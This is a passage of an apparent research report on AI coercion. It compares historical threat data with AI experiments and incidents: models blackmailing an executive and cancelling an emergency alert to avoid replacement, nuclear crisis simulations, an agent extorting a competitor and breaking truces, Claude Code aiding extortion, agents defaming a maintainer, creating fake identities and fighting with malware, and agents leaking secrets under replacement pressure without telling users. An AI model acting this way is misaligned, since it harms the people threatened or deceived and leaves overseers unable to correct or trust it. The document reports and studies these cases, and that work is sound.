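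In the hospital case, the threatener wants processors that the hospital system values at 10 and endangers patients whose deaths the system disvalues at 80. The failure of bombing to win wars is therefore weak evidence about whether this threat would work. It is stronger evidence about whether an AI system could use hostages to make a government surrender power.

### The threats nobody recorded

All these success rates depend on which threats historians know about. If a government obeys a private threat, both sides may prefer to keep it secret. Sechser found news coverage from the time, or a similar public source, for more than 90 per cent of his cases. Governments may make most of their threats in public, but it is more likely that many private threats are missing from the record.

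Earlier datasets had worse gaps. Two that researchers often use to study coercion include a dispute only if it led to military action or made war more likely, so they can miss the most successful threats, those that the target obeyed at once. They can also miss threats that the target ignored, which biases the results in the other direction. One older collection treated every war as a failed threat, including the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, which did not follow any demand. Sechser built his dataset partly to correct these errors.

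Even a complete list of threats would leave out the occasions when a state got what it wanted without making one. Suppose a nuclear-armed state wants something from 100 weaker states. Seventy give way as soon as they learn what it wants, and 6 of the other 30 concede when threatened. A state without nuclear weapons wants similar things from another 100. Only 20 give way at first, and 36 of the other 80 concede when threatened. A historian who counted explicit threats would find that the nuclear state succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the non-nuclear state 45 per cent, close to the gap in Sechser's data. Yet the nuclear state got what it wanted from 76 states and the non-nuclear state from only 56.

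These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much of the real gap arises in this way. But they show how the most frightening threateners could have the worst records. Targets who give in easily do so without an explicit threat, so a frightening threatener makes explicit threats only to the most stubborn. Fearon showed that the same kind of selection can make alliances appear to cause deterrence to fail, because an opponent that challenges a state with a strong ally was usually determined from the start.

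The bombing studies have a similar problem. A government that surrenders before the first raid, as Denmark did in 1940, doesn't appear in a list of bombing campaigns. Most governments that do appear had refused an earlier demand or never received one they could accept. Attackers may also turn to punishing civilians when they can't defeat the enemy's army, which would mean that punishment is tried in harder cases than denial.

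Data extortionists help distort the record of their own crimes. They often publish the names and files of organisations that refuse to pay, as a warning to others. Organisations that pay have good reason to keep quiet, so anyone who studied only the published names would conclude that nobody pays.

### What happens after a refusal

It is even harder to find out how often threateners carry out their threats. Sechser's dataset records whether the challenger used force, but the share of refusals that led to violence can't be calculated from his published tables, which report how often targets complied. He includes bluffs in the data because leaders had to respond without knowing which threats were serious.

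Iran's revolutionary government held American embassy staff from 1979 and rejected the United States' demands to release them. It let them go in 1981, after the American threat of force had faded. Iraq also refused to comply when the United States and its allies threatened it in 1990, and the coalition drove its army out of Kuwait.

Carrying out their threat in the war over Kuwait got the allies what they had demanded, but a threatener that switches off the hospital's ventilators still has no processors. Even a complete count of how often states attacked after a refusal would include many that went to war to take what they wanted. It would therefore exaggerate how often threateners inflict harm that is useful only as a threat.

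The Vastaamo extortion is a better comparison. After the company refused to pay, the extortionist published patients' therapy notes in batches. This brought him no money, but each batch showed that he was willing to continue. Unlike a kidnapper who kills his only hostage, he kept his leverage, because after exposing a hundred patients he could still threaten almost 33,000 others. A threatener with access to several hospitals could likewise kill the patients on one ward and repeat its demand by threatening the rest.

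The damage to the victims continued after the bargaining ended. Vastaamo went bankrupt within months. Patients who had no say in whether the company met the demand found their records online, and nobody could take back the copies strangers had made.

### What may be different for AI systems

The success rates in these studies come mostly from governments that were fighting over land and power, so treating them as forecasts for AI systems would be a mistake. Coercion between AI systems may lack some of the features that helped human victims resist and some that restrained the people threatening them.

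A government that lets its cities burn may not greatly value the people it sacrifices, but the hospital system cares about its patients. If punishment failed mainly because leaders were indifferent, a system designed to care about people would be much easier to coerce than the governments in the bombing studies. It might also lack the anger and pride that can make a person refuse a seemingly sensible bargain.

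Domestic politics could make a leader more or less likely to give in to a threat. A president who gives in to blackmail may lose the next election, which helps him refuse. Similarly, an AI system's owner could replace it after a large concession, or order it in advance to refuse. The threatener would then have to consider what the owner wants as well as what the system was built to protect.

Fear of retaliation may restrain an AI system that makes threats less than it restrains nuclear states. The owner of a system that broke into a hospital's ventilators could face retaliation or prison, but only if investigators could trace the attack. The finding that enormous threats are seldom believable may therefore hold for a government's AI system, which its opponents can identify and punish, but not for a system that nobody can connect to an owner.

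## Experiments in which language models make threats

Researchers can study AI threateners directly, rather than relying only on evidence from governments and criminals. They can put a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into an invented situation where it might achieve its goal by making a threat, and count how often it makes one. Models have made many threats in these experiments. There is much less evidence about how a model chooses what to threaten, because the best-known experiment gave it only one thing to threaten.

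### The executive's affair

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of tests on 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, describes the main test. The model worked for a fictional company and could read the company's email. It learned from the messages that the company was about to replace it and that the man behind the decision was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

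These rates depend heavily on the scenario. The researchers put the secret in the inbox and left the model little else to try. They acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm," and that a real workplace would usually offer better alternatives. The rates measure how often a model would use blackmail when it had a secret to use and almost no other way to avoid replacement, so they don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

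The test also can't show whether a model looks for the threat its victim would mind most. The researchers had chosen a secret that a married man would probably hate to see exposed, and the model only had to notice it. Carrying out the threat would have taken one email, and a model facing replacement had little to lose by sending it. To test the theory, the researchers would have needed to put several secrets in the inbox, some more damaging to the man and some riskier for the model to reveal.

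The reasoning that models wrote before acting is more informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample from a version of the test in which the model's stated goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that it could no longer pursue this goal once it was decommissioned, and that "the most effective approach would be to leverage the compromising information." Its reasoning included no wish to hurt the man. The strategic argument predicts this kind of threat without malice, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

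In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models were willing to cancel it in at least some versions. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only one that always accepted being replaced. Cancelling the alert was brute force rather than a threat, because the model demanded nothing from the executive. The result suggests that some models would accept a death as a means to an end, but not that they would think of using a hostage.

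### Why newer models stopped

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a companion to the research post by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in the blackmail test.

The research post reports that Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar situations only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked at least as well, even though the assistant in them faced no dilemma of its own and only advised people who did.

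A perfect score on the blackmail test is weaker evidence of safety when a model has trained on similar situations. Of the models Anthropic has released, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 trained on situations built like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn to avoid one kind of blackmail without becoming generally safer. Later Claude models didn't train on situations like the test, so their scores are better evidence, but Kutasov and colleagues still can't rule out other situations in which those models would do serious harm.

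Models from other developers have improved too, at least on this scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning, repeated the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test on models from several companies. Every model clearly refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail test, most responses either refused or reached the length limit while the model still seemed to be heading towards a refusal. There was so little bad behavior to reduce that the experiment could hardly show whether the prompting method helped. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder, less widely known scenarios.

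Some of the original researchers have looked for such scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from six developers in simulated jobs. Their four case studies involve secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabeling data and coaching people to disclose confidential information. None centers on a threat, but the researchers were searching for serious misbehavior of any kind, so this is only weak evidence that the newer models wouldn't make threats under the right conditions.

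### Playing a villain or passing a test

A common objection to the blackmail results is that the models were imitating fiction. Models learn from an enormous number of stories, and an AI system that faces shutdown and discovers its enemy's secret is a stock character.

Kutasov and colleagues largely agree. They think Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and didn't cover situations where the model could act on its own. In those situations, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI character to do. To check this, they changed the AI's name in a related sabotage test. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI wasn't named Claude, as if it were playing somebody else. They also trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems, none specifically about blackmail, and it misbehaved less.

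Imitation of fiction explains the behavior, but the behavior can still do harm. If a model playing a blackmailer has access to a real email account, its victim will receive a real threat. Imitation also affects what we can learn from the results about how models choose threats. A model that imitates fiction will threaten what villains usually threaten. It may threaten hostages because they are common in thrillers, even when its opponent doesn't care about them.

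Models might also behave differently because they recognise a test. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the perfect scores of newer models may overstate their safety. But models may also behave worse if they think the whole situation is a game, in which case the rates from 2025 may exaggerate the danger.

Lynch and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by choosing their main examples from runs in which the model's output never mentioned that it might be in a test. They admit that the model could still have suspected one. In their code sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs. The model covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The two rates are close, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a substantial effect of suspicion.

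The problem of models recognizing tests may be getting worse. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" about test awareness in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document it published with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, noted that this model mentioned being tested more often than two of its recent predecessors, although another set of measurements suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated this awareness, partly because reading a model's written reasoning can't reveal thoughts the model doesn't write down. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model yet on an automated audit of behavior, but the same doubt applies to that result if the model could tell it was being audited.

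Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were used in the retraining experiments, had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it in that text. They might still have guessed that such a convenient secret had been planted to test them.

### Nuclear crises between models

The victim in the blackmail tests was a fictional person whose responses had little effect on the result. In simulated crises, researchers could watch models threaten one another and respond to threats.

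Early work used fairly simple scenarios. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models considerably more aggressive. Small changes in the description of the crisis strongly affected the models' behavior. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) argues that studies of this kind usually ask for a single decision or use very simple payoffs, so the models cannot build a reputation or learn about their opponents.

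Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender through conventional warfare to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and told only that model.

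Every game included nuclear signalling by at least one side, and all but one included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of each model's games in which its actions reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
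| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into a full strike.

The threats rarely worked. The opponent reduced its own level of violence after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that involved actual nuclear use. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when losing badly. In Sechser's study of states, targets met the main demand in 41 per cent of cases. That figure isn't strictly comparable with Payne's 25 per cent, because Sechser counted only explicit demands backed by threats, while Payne counted every nuclear move.

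Payne suggests that the models may have been this stubborn because training taught them how to escalate but not how to give in, or because they believed that any concession would ruin their reputations. The prompts may also have contributed. In one scenario, the model playing the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press on.

### Bluffs, surprises and a threat to cities

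When Claude's actions were mild, they matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time. But it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

Those figures group Claude's turns by what it did, not what it said it would do. If Claude had threatened a strategic strike and then only moved some troops, the turn would count as a bluff among its mild actions. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often Claude carried out its worst threats, which would matter most to a hostage.

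A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini over the survival of a regime shows more clearly how a threat can fail. GPT-5.2 announced nuclear escalation on turn 18 but used only conventional forces. On turn 19 it announced a nuclear campaign and carried it out, and an accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2's actions often did not match its announcements, and had predicted another conventional attack. This fits Ellsberg's point that victims tend to disbelieve terrible threats, although GPT-5.2's bluffing had made its threat even harder to believe. Both sides moved at once, so Gemini also could not respond to the last announcement before the strike.

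GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when it had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a time limit. The median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game rose from nuclear posturing to a level above threatening strategic strikes. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the change.

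The closest thing to a hostage threat came from Gemini, near a deadline in a dispute over resources. It said that unless the other side stopped all operations, "we will execute a full strategic nuclear launch against Alpha's population centers." Gemini chose to threaten cities when it could have threatened the opposing army or government, but there is no sign that it did so because it had worked out what its opponent valued. The opponent, GPT-5.2, was playing a state whose values Payne hadn't varied.

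Gemini's threat seems to have achieved nothing. GPT-5.2 won both of its resource games with a deadline, and neither game ended in all-out war, so Gemini never carried out the threat.

GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians. When it used nuclear weapons, it said it was limiting them to military targets and avoiding population centres. Payne suspects that training produced this restraint, though he has no access to the details. If he is right, a threatener's inhibitions can affect what it threatens even when a worse threat is available, but we would need to know how strong they are to predict its choice.

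Payne's simulation is also a poor test of coercion because carrying out a nuclear threat could win the game outright. Two games ended with nuclear knockouts on the final turn. A model that launched under those conditions might have been trying to defeat its opponent by force rather than to extract concessions.

The models also had no way to bind themselves. Their signals were just words, so the simulation can't show what they would do with the commitment devices that worry AI researchers. Payne cites a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who found that automating a nuclear threat may make it more believable because people then have less control over it. Hammond and colleagues see this as a reason people might hand such commitments to AI agents.

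Payne argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, a nuclear weapon had been used by turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. However, two copies of Gemini escalated even sooner, although they distrusted each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other's signals and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Because each pairing played only one game, these results can't separate the effect of credibility from the differences between the models.

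The objection about fiction also applies here. The models were trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, including work that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and Payne accepts that this may have influenced them. They were also playing roles, and the prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so a model that boasted about its unpredictability in that role may have been following its instructions. Payne replies that no one is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that the simulation is useful for learning where their reasoning resembles that of human strategists and where it doesn't.

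### Threats in simulated businesses

Other experiments have lower stakes but resemble the work that companies give to AI agents. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) describes a test in which one model manages another that refuses to do a task. The researchers recorded whether the manager tried to coerce its subordinate and whether it lied about the result. The results differed clearly between developers, and Anthropic's models neither made threats nor falsely claimed success. The test can show whether a manager will make threats unprompted, but because the subordinate's values don't vary, it can't show whether a manager would look for the threat its subordinate minded most.

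Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives models more freedom to find their own leverage. Each model runs a vending machine business at the same location as its competitors, after a warning that only the most profitable agents will keep operating at the end of the year. According to the web page *Andon Labs*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut them off unless the competitor let it dictate the competitor's prices.

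This behavior comes closer than any other in these experiments to what bargaining theory predicts. Nobody had given the model a secret or a list of threats. It made the competitor dependent on its supplies and then exploited that dependence. The competitor could at first have ignored a refusal to supply it, but once it was dependent, the same refusal would hurt.

But the model's message may have been closer to a warning than a threat. By stopping the supplies, the model would lose its wholesale profits, but it might also win customers from a rival with empty shelves. If that gain were large enough, it would have had a reason to stop supplying its rival anyway. The episode was also an outlier among the model's runs, so it shows only that a model can arrive at this strategy.

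Claude Fable 5, a later model, at least considered the same plan. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes it on the appeal of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Claude Opus 4.8, released between the two, had largely abandoned such tactics, so newer models don't always behave better than older ones.

Threats also depend on a promise to spare the victim if it complies. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A rival that knew this record would have good reason to refuse a demand from Opus 5, however severe the threat. That might discourage extortion, but it might also lead to more refusals and so to more threats being carried out.

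### The missing experiment

The most direct way to test whether AI threateners aim at what their victims most disvalue is to change what the victim values and observe which threat the model chooses. None of these studies does this, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does.

An experiment could use the hospital case. One model would play the threatener and could, as before, threaten to jam the network, destroy the spare equipment or switch off the ventilators. It could also propose a trade or walk away, so it wouldn't have to choose between failure and harm. In some runs its opponent would be the hospital system, which protects the patients. In others it would be the supply system, whose only goal is to protect the spare equipment. The experimenters would tell the threatener its opponent's values in advance and keep everything else the same.

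In a third set of runs, the opponent would again protect the patients, but the threatener would lose 60 instead of 2 by switching off the ventilators. Under the earlier formula, threatening the patients would then be worth 10 to the threatener, compared with 13 for threatening the equipment. Different kinds of threatener would make different choices.

| Threatener | Opponent protects patients | Opponent protects equipment | Opponent protects patients, but harming them costs 60 |
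|---|---|---|---|
| Follows bargaining theory | Patients | Equipment | Equipment |
| Copies a villain from fiction | Patients | Patients | Patients |
| Bargains, but won't endanger people | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |

If a model threatened the patients only in the first set of runs, it would be hard to argue that it was acting out a thriller. Even 20 runs of each kind could reveal a large effect. If the model threatened patients in 15 of 20 runs against the hospital system but only 5 of 20 against the supply system, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

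A malicious threatener could make the same choices as a strategic one, so the experiment would need a second stage. In some runs the opponent would give in, and only a malicious threatener would still have a reason to harm anyone. In other runs the opponent would refuse, and the model would have to decide whether to carry out its threat at a loss to itself. Researchers could tell it either that this was its only encounter or that future opponents would see what it did. If it carried out its threats mainly when told that future opponents would see, that would support the explanation based on reputation.

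Many current models would probably refuse to threaten patients. Refusals would be informative, but they wouldn't show which threat a model would choose. Developers could therefore also test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which haven't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic already uses such a version to find out what Opus 5 could do without its safeguards. To make the test harder for models to recognise, researchers could keep the scenario unpublished and replace the hospital with an unfamiliar setting in some runs.

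Parts of the experiment already exist. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies how models respond to threats, including ones aimed at a harmless substitute. Its materials include a story in which a businessman called Dominic pressures a mayor for a city contract. The researchers can vary how much Dominic would have to spend on finding damaging information about the mayor, and therefore what it would cost him to carry out his threat. But the language model that words the threats is only following a story it has been given, and the model being tested is the one that receives them.

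The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, first in chats and then in negotiations between agents. It may use Payne's nuclear simulation as one of the settings. These tests would help provide the missing evidence on commitment, but they would not show how a model chooses what to threaten unless the researchers also varied what its opponent had to lose.

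## Reported cases of coercion involving AI agents

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations. In directed coercion like this, a person decides to make threats and an AI agent helps to make them. In undirected coercion, a person gives the agent some other task and the agent starts making threats by itself, as models did in Anthropic's blackmail tests. Only undirected cases can show what an agent would choose to do, though directed cases can show what it is able to do to a victim. Some cases fall in between, such as when an owner tells an agent never to back down and then stops watching it.

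### A criminal's use of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortion campaign against targets that included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, in which he or she falsely claimed to have permission to test the networks' security. Claude Code helped break into the networks, copied files and sorted them by their potential value. The criminal then threatened to publish the files.

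Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end," according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. The criminal had chosen extortion as the goal, but by Anthropic's account Claude chose much of the method, including which data to take and how to word the demands. The cover story of a security test may explain why Claude helped with the break-ins, but probably not why it wrote ransom notes, which such tests don't normally involve.

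Claude used victims' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. It used the other stolen files to work out what each victim would hate to see made public. The ransom notes cited exact financial figures and employee counts, and the threats drew on the regulations of the victim's industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that grew if they delayed.

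Financial records gave the extortionist some of the advantage a threatener would get from reading its victims' code. But they show only what an organisation can afford, and it may be willing to pay much less.

Anthropic published simulated versions of the documents instead of the originals. One is a ransom note that threatens to send a defence contractor's files to export-control agencies, competitors and newspapers. It lists the likely damage, up to the closure of the business, and presents the ransom as a fraction of those losses, which fits Schelling's condition for a bargain.

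The extortionist could threaten all of these harms at once without deciding which was worst, because sending the files to both a regulator and a newspaper takes little more effort than sending them to one. A threatener has to choose which harm to threaten more carefully when each additional one would take more work or expose it to more retaliation.

The simulated note also includes a threat to expose personal data. The stolen files contained employees' tax numbers and home addresses, so the threat used potential harm to employees to put pressure on their employer. Another document, a "profit plan" for an organisation that relied on donations, included a suggestion to extort its major donors individually. The Vastaamo extortionist had targeted individual patients in much the same way five years earlier, without such an agent.

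Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a tool to detect similar activity. The company didn't say whether any of the organisations paid, so the case isn't evidence that tailored threats work better than crude ones. It is still the best evidence that an AI agent can find out what a particular victim fears losing and build a demand around it, at least when a person wants it to.

### The attack on a software maintainer

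In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code, and it had reserved this task for beginners. As Shambaugh recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent researched his past work and looked for personal information about him. It then published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy and got some facts wrong.

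The agent had targeted the volunteer's reputation, which someone working on a public project might well fear losing. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including that "research is weaponizable" because a contributor's history can be used to make him look like a hypocrite.

But the posts that Shambaugh quoted contain no threat. The agent didn't warn him before it published, or offer to take the post down if he accepted the code. It harmed him after he had refused, which is retaliation. Shambaugh saw the post as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software, and it may have put some pressure on him to change his mind. Other maintainers who have read about the attack might accept the next agent's code to avoid similar treatment, even if no agent threatens them.

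The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that its operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced, the operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and claimed to have told the agent only to "act more professional" after people complained.

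A file describing the agent's personality may have made the attack more likely. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you," and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Even if nobody ordered the attack, a person may have encouraged it unintentionally.

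Shambaugh thought it 75 per cent likely that the agent had acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human had pretended to be an AI agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. But nobody could verify the operator's story, and the operator had good reason to play down any involvement. 404 Media was more sceptical. In *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, it called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and pointed out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had clearly come from humans.

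Shambaugh argued that it made little difference who was responsible, because either way targeted harassment had become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is mostly right for the person under attack, but who was responsible greatly affects what we can learn from the case about AI agents. If the operator ordered the post, the case is another example of a person using an agent to hurt someone, as in the 2025 extortion.

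The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making. But about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. The agent apologised, and its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

### Fake supporters

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a more elaborate attempt to influence a maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.

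Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent argued with him, then used another fake account to vouch for the code. Demir told Reuters that the two accounts had made him doubt his judgement, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He checked again and found that he was right, and the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

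Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it access to the internet, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and not told it to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. That belief could push a model towards misconduct, as in the laboratory blackmail tests. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

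Such behavior was rare even in these conditions. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In its technical report, quoted by Simon Willison, AISI calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people. If the agent thought they were part of the exercise, the case is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

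The agent used deception, which was probably its own idea, but it didn't coerce the maintainer. AISI and Scientific American both wrote that it had pressured him, but neither described a threat to harm him if he refused. The fake accounts made it look as if other people trusted the code, so that accepting it would seem safe, whereas a threat makes refusing seem dangerous. A victim of extortion also has to know what the extortionist wants, and this maintainer would have conceded something without realising it.

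The threats in the 2025 extortion were real, and a human wanted them made. The two attacks on maintainers were probably the agents' own work, but they involved no known threats. Evidence of AI coercion that no human directed still comes from simulations, where models have blackmailed a fictional executive and threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies.

### Incidents without a demand

AI companies disclosed many more incidents in the autumn of 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations. The cases it started with were intrusions rather than threats, in which its models might have bypassed an organisation's security or disrupted its services.

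In July an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that spam filters caught it before it reached investigators. The agent demanded nothing from anyone, though a false accusation could be a powerful threat. It was running an automated test on randomly selected websites, and Anthropic described the tip as unintended.

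The company took more than two months to notice. If a developer doesn't know what its own agent has done, a victim will find it even harder to identify the agent and retaliate.

### Conflict between agents

No public report up to November 2026 appears to describe one AI agent using a threat to extort another outside a simulation. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes the most striking conflict between agents, which took place in an Anthropic experiment. Several agents shared a computer system, and each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed.

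Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and began to fight. They shut down each other's processes and, according to *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026), even used self-replicating malware. A human who had given them their orders might have seen at once that the agents were only getting in each other's way. Fearon's explanation of war as a result of private information fits this well, since no agent knew what the others had been told to do.

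The agents fought by brute force. A better test of whether agents turn to threats would give each one something its rivals couldn't take by force, such as a password or control of a bank account.

*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a simulation by the start-up Emergence in which agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it, and voted to "kill" another agent. A group could use such a vote to coerce an agent by offering to spare it if it complied, but Barkley mentions no such offer.

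TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an AE Studio study of something closer to bargaining. Nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while keeping a token, a kind of password, secret. Other agents ran a forum that had the solution, but to get it, the coding agents first had to hand over the token and run an unknown program. Agents leaked the token in 15 per cent of 181 trials and ran the program in 24 per cent. On ordinary forums, the rates were 2 per cent and zero.

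The forum offered a dishonest trade. The pressure came from the researchers, who told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34 per cent ran the program, compared with 19 per cent of those under no such pressure. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) reports a similar outcome in an experiment by Hannah Fry with an agent called Cass. If the prospect of replacement can make an agent break its owner's rules, another AI system might be able to exploit that prospect without endangering any people.

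A user might never hear about a successful threat of this kind. In the AE Studio experiment, 43 agents gave up the token to join the forum. Only 8 of them told their users without prompting, though all 43 admitted it when the researchers asked directly.

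## Refusing to give in to threats

The hospital system's designers could build it to never give anything up in response to a threat. If the threatener can read this in the system's code, it will expect to lose 2 by switching off the ventilators and to get no processors in return, so it does better by leaving the hospitals alone. The patients are then safe from extortion because the system would let them die rather than hand over processors.

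Such a policy needs a way to tell threats from other bad news. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning, and an owner who ignores it will lose the house. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* and the discussion below it, Samin distinguishes threats from other harms by asking why the harm is coming. If someone pushed the boulder because drivers swerve, swerving will bring more boulders. This distinction gives threateners a reason to disguise their threats as accidents, or to send messengers who have no authority to negotiate. Samin's answer is to treat a threat the same way even if whatever delivers it can't respond to anything the victim does.

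### Deciding after the threat arrives

Suppose the threatener has already bound itself to switch off the ventilators unless it receives processors worth 39. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| What happens | Threatener | Hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the system concedes | 39 | −39 |
| Threat, and the system refuses | −2 | −80 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects, treating everything the act can't influence as fixed. The hospital system can't undo a threat it has already received. Conceding loses 39 and refusing loses 80, so the system concedes. A threatener that foresees this will make the threat and gain 39.

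Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in. A policy of conceding invites the threat and loses 39, whereas a policy of refusing loses nothing against a threatener that predicts correctly, because the threat is never sent. The system therefore refuses, even after it has received the threat.

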